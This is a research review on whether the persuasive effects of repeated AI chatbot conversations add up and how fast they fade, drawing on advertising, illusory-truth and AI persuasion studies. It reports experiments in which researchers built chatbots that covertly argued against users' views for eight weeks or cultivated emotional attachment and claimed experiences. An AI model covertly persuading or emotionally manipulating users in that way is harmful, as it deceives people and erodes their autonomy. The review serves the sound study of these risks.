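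Raw data can also show false wear-out. MarketingSherpa (2004) reported that response to a campaign "plummets" after five views and that the response rate at the first view was almost three and a half times the overall rate. Such a pattern can appear even when an ad stays equally effective, because people who buy leave the audience. Suppose 1,000 people see an ad, 100 of them are interested, and each interested person has a 50% chance of buying at every viewing. The response rate falls from 5% at the first viewing to 2.6% at the second and 1.4% at the third, only because fewer interested people remain.

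Using an AI company's chat logs could bias estimates of how the effects of repeated messages add up. People who discuss immigration with an assistant 30 times probably care more about it than people who raise it once, and anyone who finds the assistant pushy may stop raising it. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning the number of persuasive exposures and comparing everyone by the number they were assigned, including those who quit early.

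### Randomized tests of frequency and timing

Yahoo sometimes sold its front page to two advertisers at once and switched between their ads every second. Visitors who arrived on even seconds saw one ad, and those who arrived on odd seconds saw the other, so someone who came ten times might by chance see a particular ad twice or eight times. Lewis (2010) used this chance variation in his doctoral thesis to separate the effect of repetition from the habits of frequent visitors.

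Returns fell significantly after one or two views for some campaigns, while for others the fiftieth view had as much effect as the first. When Lewis ignored the differences between light and heavy users, some campaigns seemed to have increasing returns, as a threshold would predict. Using random variation in the number of views, Lewis found no increasing returns, and little or no wear-out in many campaigns that seemed to wear out in the raw data.

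This is strong evidence that repetition does not always lose its effect quickly, but Lewis measured clicks and new accounts. If an ad works by reaching people at the right moment, fifty views give it fifty separate chances to do so, which is different from moving one person's opinion fifty times in the same direction.

Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, varied the number and timing of ads on a restaurant search site in India, in eleven experiments covering 211,135 users. On each visit, software randomly either showed no ads for the test restaurant or gave every page a chance of showing one. On first visits, the chance of seeing ads raised the share of users who looked up the restaurant's phone number from 0.23% to 0.34%.

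Part of the effect carried over to later visits and reduced the effect of new ads. Sahni estimated that five ads on a second visit had a third as much effect on people who had seen five on their first visit as on people who had seen none. These results are consistent with diminishing returns.

Ads seemed to work better when visits were spaced further apart. Among people who saw at least three ads on their second visit, 4.4% opened the restaurant's page on their third visit if the first two visits were more than a week apart, compared with 2.5% if they were closer together. But users chose when to come back, and frequent visitors may have different tastes. When Sahni adjusted for the number of ads and the time between visits, a longer gap made the second visit's ads significantly more effective among people whose first two visits were no more than 15 days apart, but not when all gaps were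 included. The spacing result is also based on a small part of the sample, since only 11% of users returned at all.

The standard adstock formula can't produce a benefit from spacing, because moving any ad further from the purchase always lowers the total adstock. With k = 0.5, ads one and two weeks before a purchase leave an adstock of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Moving the earlier ad back to four weeks before the purchase reduces the total to 0.56.

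Sahni instead adapted a model of human memory. In a simplified form, an ad seen t days ago has strength t^(−d), with decay rate d = b + cM, where M is the strength of the memory of earlier ads when the ad appears. An ad therefore fades faster if it appears while that memory is still strong. With b = c = 0.5 and a purchase two weeks after the second of two ads, the ads' combined strength at the purchase is 0.33 if they were one day apart and 0.38 if they were two weeks apart. If the purchase came one day after the second ad, the ads shown one day apart would have the higher combined strength. In the version published in 2015, Sahni again rejected the standard adstock model in favor of the memory model.

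Psychologists have studied the spacing effect since Hermann Ebbinghaus described it in 1885. *A Meta-analysis of the Spacing Effect in Verbal Learning* (Janiszewski et al., 2003) used 97 studies to examine when spacing helps people remember repeated information. Most of this research concerns memory rather than agreement, but it is a reason not to assume that ten conversations with an AI in one week have the same effect as ten spread over ten weeks.

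### Repetition and belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times. Participants saw obscure but true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated how interesting each statement was. A week later, they rated how true these and some new statements were on a scale from 1 to 6.

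| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating, 51 participants | Average truth rating, 57 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

One earlier exposure to a statement raised its rating by 0.51 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. In the second experiment, that one exposure produced half of the total gain from 27 exposures. The next eight together added 0.52 points, or about 0.07 each, and the 18 after that added only 0.09, or 0.005 each.

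Hassan and Barber call the curve logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the number of encounters adds the same amount and the total never stops growing. A logarithm did fit their data better than a straight line, but the ratings level off faster than a logarithmic curve does. The first doubling added 0.62 points. If every doubling had added that much, nine earlier exposures would have raised the rating by about 2.1 points instead of 1.14. None of the differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures was statistically significant. The ratings may have reached a plateau, or 57 participants may have been too few to detect a slow further rise.

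Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for signs of publication bias, repeating a statement raised its perceived truth by an average of 0.37 SD. The effect was 0.41 SD for standard statements such as trivia but 0.17 SD for news headlines. It was 0.42 SD if people did an unrelated task when they first saw a statement, such as rating how interesting it was, but 0.10 SD if they judged whether it was true. When studies cued people at first exposure that a statement was false, repetition on average made it less believable.

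Repetition can also make people like things more. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to prefer an unfamiliar picture, word or name after seeing it several times. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking rose until about 62 exposures and then fell. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment on voting and invented news coverage, describes earlier findings that the effect is reliable at about ten presentations but can reverse for some material, especially at 30 or more. The number of exposures at which liking peaks evidently varies with the material and the setting, so researchers can't simply apply a number from this work to conversations.

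### How far a chatbot resembles an ad

Unlike an ad that repeats one message, a chatbot can make a new argument in each conversation or answer an objection the person raised last week. If that objection was the main obstacle to persuading them, the second conversation could have a larger effect than the first. People should also take longer to get bored when the wording changes, and rewording may preserve the benefits of repetition. Ye and colleagues found an average illusory truth effect of 0.63 SD when statements were repeated in different words and 0.36 SD when the wording was identical. The difference was not significant, and only 16 estimates involved rewording, but there was no sign that rewording weakened the effect.

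On the other hand, one AI conversation is already a large dose. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, far more than could fit in a 30-second ad. If arguments have diminishing returns and the model uses its best ones first, the first conversation may produce much of the possible effect. A second might then add as little as the tenth showing of an ad.

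People may also notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief in the claim. A chatbot that reaches the same conclusion every week may raise the same suspicion even if it never repeats an argument. If a user has a 2% chance of noticing covert persuasion in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of noticing it at least once in 50 conversations is 64%.

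Psychological findings on repetition may apply better to covert persuasion than to open argument, at least until the user notices. The illusory truth effect nearly disappeared when participants judged whether claims were true, as someone debating a chatbot about immigration does. Someone who asks for help with a letter and reads a political claim in passing is more like the participants who rated how interesting trivia was.

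Even if a chatbot never ran out of good arguments, how fast its effects fade would limit the total shift in opinion it could produce. Suppose each weekly conversation adds 9 percentage points and a tenth of the accumulated shift remains by the next one. The shift measured straight after a conversation would then level off at 10 points, according to the adstock formula.

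## How long the effect of an AI conversation lasts

That example arbitrarily assumed that a tenth of the shift survived from one week to the next. Retention is the share of an immediate persuasive effect still measurable after a stated time, and it determines how much the effects of repeated conversations can add up. If nothing is left by the next conversation, a person is no more persuaded after the hundredth than after the first. If half is left each time, the adstock formula limits the total to twice the effect of one conversation.

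To measure retention, researchers ask the same people the same question weeks or months later, compare the treatment and control groups again, and divide the new difference by the original one. If a difference of 10 percentage points has shrunk to 4, retention is 40%.

### The first two months

In the early and influential study *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a model argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. There is less reason to expect a change in policy opinions to last, because those opinions also depend on values and people go on hearing arguments from both sides. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims that evidence can contradict, and its believers may never have heard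 a detailed rebuttal.

In the first of their three British studies, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up a month later with people who had discussed policy with GPT-4o. For conversations on a set of ten issues, 36% of the immediate effect remained, compared with 42% for a second round of conversations that covered many more issues.

*Deep canvassing using AI* reports similar retention among 1,111 American adults. Deep canvassing is a long, emotionally engaged conversation that encourages people to take someone else's perspective. Participants either had this kind of conversation with a model about immigration or talked with the model about a neutral topic. The immigration conversation raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15 SD, and 30 to 40% of its effects remained five weeks later, or only about 0.05 SD. Even if everyone had returned for the follow-up, the standard error would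 have been about 0.06 SD before any adjustment for earlier answers, so the retention figure is rough.

Lin and colleagues surveyed their American voters again more than a month after the conversations, and 84% responded. They estimated how much of the effect persisted with a regression rather than by comparing the randomized groups. The regression predicted how far each person's candidate preference had moved by the follow-up from how far it had moved during the conversation, adjusting for the first rating. The coefficient was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), which they interpret as 34% of the effect persisting.

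This method has more statistical power than a comparison of groups, but it can find retention where there is none. Suppose the conversations changed nobody's mind, and each rating is a person's true opinion plus a random error that accounts for a tenth of the variation in ratings. The second rating would still help to predict the third, because both measure the same opinion, and its coefficient would be about 0.47. Lin and colleagues' supporting simulations leave out such errors in the first two ratings. Comparing the groups directly avoids the problem and gives a retention of 26% for candidate preference, which is not significantly different from zero.

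In Walter's (2025) study of 811 Americans, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a GPT-4o chatbot tried to move people to the center of a seven-point scale on support for Ukraine, while a control chatbot discussed the same subject without arguing. The persuasive chatbot brought people about 0.39 points closer to the center than the control did. The difference was still statistically significant when 70% of participants answered again an average of 29 days later. But Walter instructed the control chatbot to leave people more confident in the opinions they already held, so the control group may not be a neutral baseline.

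The only sign of an effect growing over time comes from a very small experiment. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss immoral acts with a chatbot that pushed them toward harsher or milder judgments. Among the 47 who returned after two weeks, the shifts had grown slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The result is therefore evidence against rapid fading, but it is not evidence of growth.

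### Five months and longer

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up in September 2026, when they invited back everyone from their comparison of AI with skilled humans. Of the 4,055 people in the three attitude studies, 2,782 (69%) rated their opinions again 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months).

| Persuader | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp, 95% interval) | Share left |
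|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | about 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | about 5% |

The AI's lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) but remained significant. The share of each effect that remained is much less certain than it appears in the table. If we divide the ends of each interval by the immediate effect, retention could be 3% to 26% for the AI and 0% to 26% for humans. The data therefore don't establish that AI persuasion lasts proportionally longer than human persuasion.

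Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than that of human persuaders, though there was a plausible reason to expect it. Psychologists have found that opinions last longer when people have thought an argument through, and the AI's long, almost instant messages may have left people less room to think of objections than the slower human messages did. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a shift that lasts for months is hard to explain as inattention, or as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

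Behavior may not follow the same course. Four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave out of a new £1 bonus.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) followed people for eighteen weeks. Participants either argued with GPT-3.5 about whether to legalize the sale of kidneys or, in the control group, wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Sheen expected conversation to have lasting effects because it makes people put their thoughts into words and answer counterarguments. Of the 632 participants, 499 responded after one week, 449 after seven weeks, and 350 (55%) after eighteen weeks.

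On a nine-point scale, the AI groups moved about 0.57 points toward legalization immediately after the conversation. At eighteen weeks they were still 0.32 points above where they had started, a significant change, and Sheen concludes that conversational AI can produce long-term attitude change. But the AI groups did not differ significantly from the control group at seven or eighteen weeks. The control group had drifted down by 0.04 points at eighteen weeks, which puts the effect at 0.36 points. The reported test statistic implies an interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the effect could have disappeared entirely or persisted in full.

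Sheen also reports that only arguments in the form of a story still worked at seven weeks. This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer, because the result for stories was barely significant (p = 0.045), the result for utilitarian arguments just missed significance (p = 0.08), and opinion change did not differ significantly between the conditions.

### What distorts retention figures

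Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but people then decide whether to answer a second survey. If 30% drop out and those who return keep 40% of the effect, the true average could be as low as 28%, because the dropouts may have kept none of it. Lin and colleagues assumed this for the 16% they lost, and their estimate of the share kept fell from about a third to a quarter. Dropout distorts the results more when it differs between groups, for instance if people who disliked being argued with stay away. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked with the AI returned at the same rate as those who had talked with humans. The AI's advantage also held when they reweighted the data and allowed for unequal dropout.

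Memory is a second source of error. Someone who remembers choosing 70 after the conversation may choose 70 again to be consistent, even if the arguments no longer convince them. A control group can't correct for this, because its members have no changed answer to remember. The risk should be greatest after a week or two and small after ten months, so early follow-ups may overstate how much of the effect remains.

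Walter did the most to prevent this. The follow-up on Ukraine came from a different researcher account, with a new layout and extra questions on other subjects, so that it looked like an unrelated study. This also made it harder for participants to guess which answer the researcher wanted. Remembering the conversation may matter more than remembering its arguments. In a second experiment by Sheen with 867 people, those who reported a vivid memory of the conversation had changed their opinions more, but how accurately they recalled the argument made no difference.

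News can also change opinions between the two surveys. A control group removes any shift that both groups share, but that group may hear in the news the arguments that the treatment group heard from the AI. Its opinions then move toward the treatment group's, and researchers may mistake this for the effect fading. The follow-up to the immigration conversations took place during the 2024 American election, when participants would have heard a great deal about immigration from both parties.

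Finally, many follow-ups are too small to detect what remains of the effect. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a study needs about six times as many people as it would to detect the original effect if 40% of it remains, and about 44 times as many if 15% remains. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, 83% of scenarios produced a significant immediate effect, but only 41% produced a significant difference between the groups at follow-up.

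In the vote-choice results, the pro-Harris model's effect on the share intending to vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points at first and 3.0 at follow-up, while the pro-Trump model's effect on the share intending to vote for Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04. This difference in persistence is probably noise, because both follow-up intervals are about 5 points wide and they overlap heavily.

### Fading slows with time

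The two British projects by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best basis for estimating how the effect fades over time, since both used large online samples and similar policy questions. Together they suggest that roughly 40% of the effect remains after one month and 15% after ten months.

The effect can't fade at a constant rate if 40% of it remains after one month and 15% after ten. If 40% survived each month, only about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) would remain after ten months. An initial shift of 12.9 pp would have shrunk to about 0.001 pp, but it was still 1.9 pp at the follow-up. A constant rate that left 15% after ten months would leave about 83% after one, twice the share measured at one month. The effect must lose most of its size early and then fade more slowly.

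A simple curve that passes through both points is

retention after m months = 0.4 × m^(−0.435)

The formula gives the share of the effect that remains as 30% after two months, 20% after five and 14% after a year. It does not work for the first three or four days, when it puts retention above 100%.

Two data points are not enough to show that this is the right curve. Another possibility is that about 15% of the effect is permanent and the rest shrinks each month to about 30% of what it was the month before. This could happen if a minority of people were truly convinced and everyone else drifted back to their old opinions within weeks. The two curves differ by less than eight percentage points at every whole month of the first year, but under the first, the effect eventually disappears instead of levelling off at about 15% of its original size.

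Differences between the projects could also partly explain the difference between the two points. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o, while the later follow-up pools several newer models, which may have had more lasting effects. The follow-up also includes people who had talked with the AI only five months earlier, so retention at exactly ten months is probably a little below 15%. No large study has measured the same people at one month and again at ten. Sheen did measure the same people repeatedly, and the gap between the AI and control groups was about as large at eighteen weeks as at seven. This is consistent with the effect fading more slowly over time, but the estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence of it.

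### What monthly conversations would add up to

The shape of the curve matters much more for a long series of conversations than for a single one. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month on the same issue. Right after the third, the total shift is the full effect of that conversation plus what is left of the second after one month and of the first after two. If 40% of the remaining effect survives each month, the total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 times the effect of one conversation. With the slowing curve, it is 1 + 0.4 + 0.30 = 1.70 times. The table continues the calculation, giving the total right after each conversation.

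| Monthly conversations | Constant fading | Slowing curve | 15% permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 10.0 |

Under constant fading, the total effect almost reaches its maximum after six conversations, and later ones only maintain it. Under the other two curves, the total has no maximum because old conversations keep contributing. A year of monthly conversations has about twice the effect forecast from the one-month figure alone.

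The gap between the two fading assumptions is wider if the outcome comes later. For an election a month after the twelfth conversation, the remaining effect is 0.67 times that of one fresh conversation if the effect fades at a constant rate, and 2.5 times if the fading slows over time.

These totals are uncertain because retention at ten months is uncertain. A slowing curve through the two points gives a total of 2.1 after twelve conversations if retention was 3%, the low end of its range, and 4.3 if it was 26%. Both are above the 1.7 under constant fading, so the conclusion that fading slows matters more here than the exact curve.

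These totals also rest on the assumption that every conversation adds as much as the first and fades in the same way. They would be lower if later conversations had less effect, and higher if a later conversation reinforced what remained of an earlier one, so that both faded more slowly. The assumption cannot hold for effects as large as the AI's immediate 12.9 pp. Multiplying that by 3.3 gives a shift of about 43 points, which would take anyone who began above 57 past the end of the scale.

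## Experiments that repeat the AI exposure

Experiments are needed to determine whether later conversations add as much persuasive effect as the first, but few AI experiments have repeated the exposure. The longest lasted eight weeks and tested covert persuasion during ordinary use of an assistant, rather than a series of open arguments.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot quietly argued against the user's earlier view of it. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

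Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by about a tenth as much as the one overt conversation (0.034 SD compared with 0.36 SD). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation shifted them by 21.

The 21-point shift from the overt conversation also makes it unlikely that the covert effect was small because these participants were unusually stubborn, or because few people ever change their minds about this policy. The shift is about as large as the one on immigration that Chen and colleagues, including Kalla, found when they tested chatbots in a survey experiment.

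If the three groups were equal in size and earlier answers predicted half of the variation in later ones, the covert result would have a standard error of about 0.03 SD and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.09 SD. That interval would exclude effects at least a third as large as the overt conversation's, but it would include zero and effects more than twice the estimate. On the yes-or-no question, the interval would run from about −2 to 4 percentage points. An experiment this precise would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD, so the data support "little effect" much better than "no effect".

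The 0.034 SD figure is an average over everyone who received the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy, so it is a poor measure of how persuasive covert arguments are when people encounter them.

### Few exposures, weak arguments or no accumulation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Covert persuasion could fail at either step. Users may rarely have raised the policy, so that few of them received any argument, or the covert arguments may have been too weak to convince the users who received them. A third possibility, over eight weeks, is that each exposure had some effect but did not add to the effect of earlier ones.

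The table gives an invented example of each explanation except fading. All three examples produce the average shift of 0.034 SD that Kalla measured after eight weeks, but they would give different results if the experiment changed.

| Explanation | Users who raise the policy | Exposures for each of them | Effect of each exposure (SD) | Average shift after 16 weeks (SD) | Average shift after 8 weeks if the chatbot raises the policy weekly (SD) |
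|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few exposures | 9.4% | 1 | 0.36 | 0.068 | at least 0.36 |
| Weak arguments | 100% | 8 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| No accumulation | 100% | 8 | 0.034 for the first, 0 after that | 0.034 | 0.034 |

If users rarely raised the policy, Kalla's result is a poor guide to the effect of a chatbot that brings up politics itself. If the arguments were weak, a longer campaign would have a larger effect, but the effect would grow slowly. If the effects did not accumulate, neither having the chatbot bring up politics nor running a longer campaign would make a difference.

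If repeated exposures didn't add up, the total effect would still equal that of a single exposure. But it was only a tenth of the effect of one overt conversation, so a lack of accumulation alone can't explain the result. Either most users were never exposed, or a covert exposure had a much weaker effect than an overt conversation.

Fading isn't enough to explain the gap either. The curve fitted to the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which fading slows over time, implies that about half of the combined effect of exposures spread evenly over eight weeks would remain at the end. That much fading could reduce a shift of 0.07 SD to 0.034 SD, but it couldn't reduce a shift of 0.36 SD that far.

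People probably rarely bring up any one policy with an AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up 77% of use. Political questions could fall under information seeking, but a single economic policy can only be a small part of that. If someone has three conversations a day for eight weeks (168 in total) and one conversation in 1,700 touches on the policy, the chance that it comes up at least once is about 9%. That is enough to produce Kalla's result even if every covert exposure is as persuasive as an overt conversation.

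The evidence on weak arguments is mixed. Hiding the intent to persuade should, if anything, help the persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covered 60 British policy issues, participants were less persuaded when a card shown before the chat disclosed the chatbot's intent and exact instructions.

Promotion seems to work less well when it is subtle. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports which books people chose after a single chat with a shopping assistant. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. When the assistant promoted sponsored books, 61.1% of people chose one, and when it did so subtly, 40.7% did. Measured against chance, the subtle version had about half the effect. Someone choosing a book has asked for a recommendation and may have no strong preference, so a political opinion could be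 harder to change.

Covert arguments are also likely to be brief. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage over skilled humans to the amount of information it supplied, and a remark slipped into help with a household budget can't contain much. A chatbot that isn't trying to persuade may have no effect at all. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side shifted people's answers considerably. Models that discussed the issue in their default way had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

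Some users may also have noticed that the chatbot kept disagreeing with them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28%. Even if every user in Kalla's experiment had become suspicious, a reduction of that size would lower the effect from 0.36 SD to 0.26 SD.

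None of these penalties alone comes close to tenfold, although together they could. Rare exposure is more likely to be the main cause, because it requires only that people use chatbots as they ordinarily do. Researchers could test this with conversation logs by comparing the users in each group who ever raised the policy. The comparison is fair because the covert chatbot behaves like the unmodified one until the policy first comes up.

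### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. Earlier that month, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli made a similar argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), writing that although AI models can out-debate people in studies, they can't make people listen in other settings.

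This argument is about how often persuasion happens, not how large the effect is when it does. The 21-point shift may be quite accurate for people who do choose to argue with a chatbot about the policy.

The best reply to Kalla is that the experiment tested a very passive persuader, a covert chatbot that waited for its subject to come up. A chatbot that raised the subject itself would not depend on the user's interests, though it would be easier to notice and more likely to annoy. No group had more than one overt conversation, so the experiment can't show whether further conversations would add to the first one's effect of 0.36 SD. A custom-built chatbot used for at most eight weeks may also have less influence than a companion someone has confided in for a year.

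The chatbot argued about one policy and always against the user's existing view. Someone trying to change people's general outlook, such as whether they trust government, would have opportunities in far more conversations and would push everyone in the same direction, including people with no firm view.

These replies identify risks that the experiment did not test, but they are not evidence that those risks are large. A few other trials provide relevant evidence about repeated argument and trust, but none measured the effect of repeated political persuasion against a neutral control.

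### Four weekly debates

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, who each had one conversation a week for four weeks in the spring of 2025. Each person discussed the same topic every week (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) with the same model, randomly assigned from four. Every conversation lasted ten turns. Afterward, participants rated how firmly they still held their original position and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also divided a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a related charity.

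In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that participants' convictions stayed largely stable over four weeks. They call this "longitudinal inertia" and suggest that some people keep their initial opinions even after repeated AI arguments. Participants who reported more opinion change tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking hard about problems.

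Talk2AI has no control group that had neutral conversations, which is a basic weakness in a test of repeated persuasion. Every participant talked with one of the four models about a disputed topic, so the study can't show whether ratings would have drifted without the arguments. The title's claim that only susceptible people can be persuaded has the same problem, since the traits might predict who reports having changed rather than who changed because of the AI.

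The researchers didn't vary the number of conversations either. Everyone in the final dataset had four, so the effect of a fourth conversation can't be separated from the effect of another three weeks passing. The researchers asked for ratings only after each conversation, so the first rating would already include any effect of the first conversation. If ratings then stayed stable, this could mean that no conversation persuaded people, or that the first one did and the next three only maintained its effect.

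The models were not set up to persuade especially hard. Their hidden instructions told them to point out fallacies in the participant's reasoning, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject, but gave them no position to defend. Participants had to write at least 50 words in their first message and saw cards that encouraged them to challenge the model. Writing out and defending a position may have made them more attached to it.

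Dropout could also have distorted the results. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 (31%) completed all four conversations, and 770 passed the quality checks. People who found the debates tiresome or lost interest in the topic were probably less likely to finish. Talk2AI is therefore only weak evidence against persuasion accumulating over repeated conversations, although a large weekly drop in conviction would probably have shown up despite these flaws.

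### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with more sessions per person than any other described here. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create five levels of "relationship-seeking" behavior. At the highest level, the model was humorous, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At the lowest, it was formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional life or British policy.

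A separate single-session trial of 1,506 people served as a comparison. The researchers recruited both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to the trials, which weakens comparisons between the two.

People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first session, on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment, however, grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, and these ratings rose over the month, faster with the warm chatbots than with the cold ones. When the trials ended, people could choose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and the odds that they did were twice as high after a month as after a single session.

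Kirk and colleagues also found that, after a month, people who had used the warm chatbots were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious than people who had used the cold ones. In the single-session trial, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. The researchers conclude that this shift requires repeated interactions.

The timing of the surveys weakens that conclusion. People in the month-long trial answered on their last day of conversation, while those in the single-session trial answered about five weeks after theirs. If one session had also caused a shift of 4.9 points and 40% of that shift had lasted, about 2 points would have remained, which a trial of that size could hardly distinguish from 0.9. Fading could therefore explain the result as well as a need for repetition could.

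Even so, the shift after a month contrasts with Kalla's result. The warm chatbots' manner gave users some evidence about AI consciousness in every conversation, even when the subject didn't come up. A month of use can evidently change a belief when the influence is always present. The comparison is between warm and cold chatbots, though, so part of the 4.9-point difference may come from cold chatbots making AI seem less conscious. A chatbot may also change beliefs about itself more easily than beliefs about economic policy.

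The same trial could provide more evidence on political persuasion. In a group of about a thousand people, the AI argued for a policy proposal each day, and participants rated their support before and after. But participants chose the proposals from menus of 25, so a month of sessions could cover many issues. The weekly attempts to persuade participants to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity are closer to repeated persuasion on one question. Kirk and colleagues reserved their analysis of these influence tasks for a separate paper.

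### Trust in a familiar adviser

Repeated conversations may make an AI more persuasive even if it never returns to the same issue, because people may come to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that single-conversation experiments would then understate persuasion. If people instead learn from experience when to ignore an assistant, those experiments would overstate it.

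In four experiments, the researchers had people answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a chatbot, one after another. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. They used the fifth conversation to test how much the chatbot's record in the first four mattered.

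Experience mattered only if participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, people followed a chatbot with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the good one 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, so they did not learn to avoid bad advice. Trust started high and fell when participants saw mistakes, rather than growing as the chatbot proved reliable.

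If that pattern holds more widely, familiarity may give an assistant less of an advantage than the idea of a trusted companion suggests, because people already give an unfamiliar assistant much of their trust. A slanted assistant might also keep its influence for a long time, since people can rarely check political claims against a correct answer. However, these experiments used five short conversations about questions with correct answers, and the first experiment had only 123 participants, all students. They did not test whether months of useful help or an emotional bond makes political arguments more persuasive.

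Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy thinking hard were best at resisting persuasion, the opposite of the pattern in Talk2AI. But Jones and colleagues measured whether people changed their answers, whereas the Italian participants reported how much they thought they had changed. People who like thinking may be more willing to say that a debate affected them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial with 992 people in which repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close an AI seemed more than personalization did. These perceptions may or may not lead people to agree with the AI.

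### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can also study long exposure by interrupting it. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 on the study's measure, and the difference was still present two weeks after people resumed using AI. Participants also met more people in person and spent more time socializing.

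The trial measured social life instead of political opinion, but the same design could estimate how an assistant that people already use affects their views. It doesn't require a chatbot built for the study, paid conversations or deliberate persuasion. But a two-week break would not reveal lasting changes in opinion from earlier months of use, and people who give up an assistant may replace it with news, friends or a search engine, each with its own slant. Small effects would also be hard to detect, because with 625 people in two equal groups, the standard error is about 0.08 SD before adjusting for earlier answers. That is more than twice the effect that Kalla found for eight weeks of covert persuasion.

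## What personalization adds

An assistant with memory stores more about people the longer they use it, so in deployed products repeated exposure and personalization tend to occur together. Researchers use "personalization" to mean tailoring based on a profile or on memory of earlier conversations, but also adaptation within a conversation, where the model starts with no facts about the person and adjusts to what they write.

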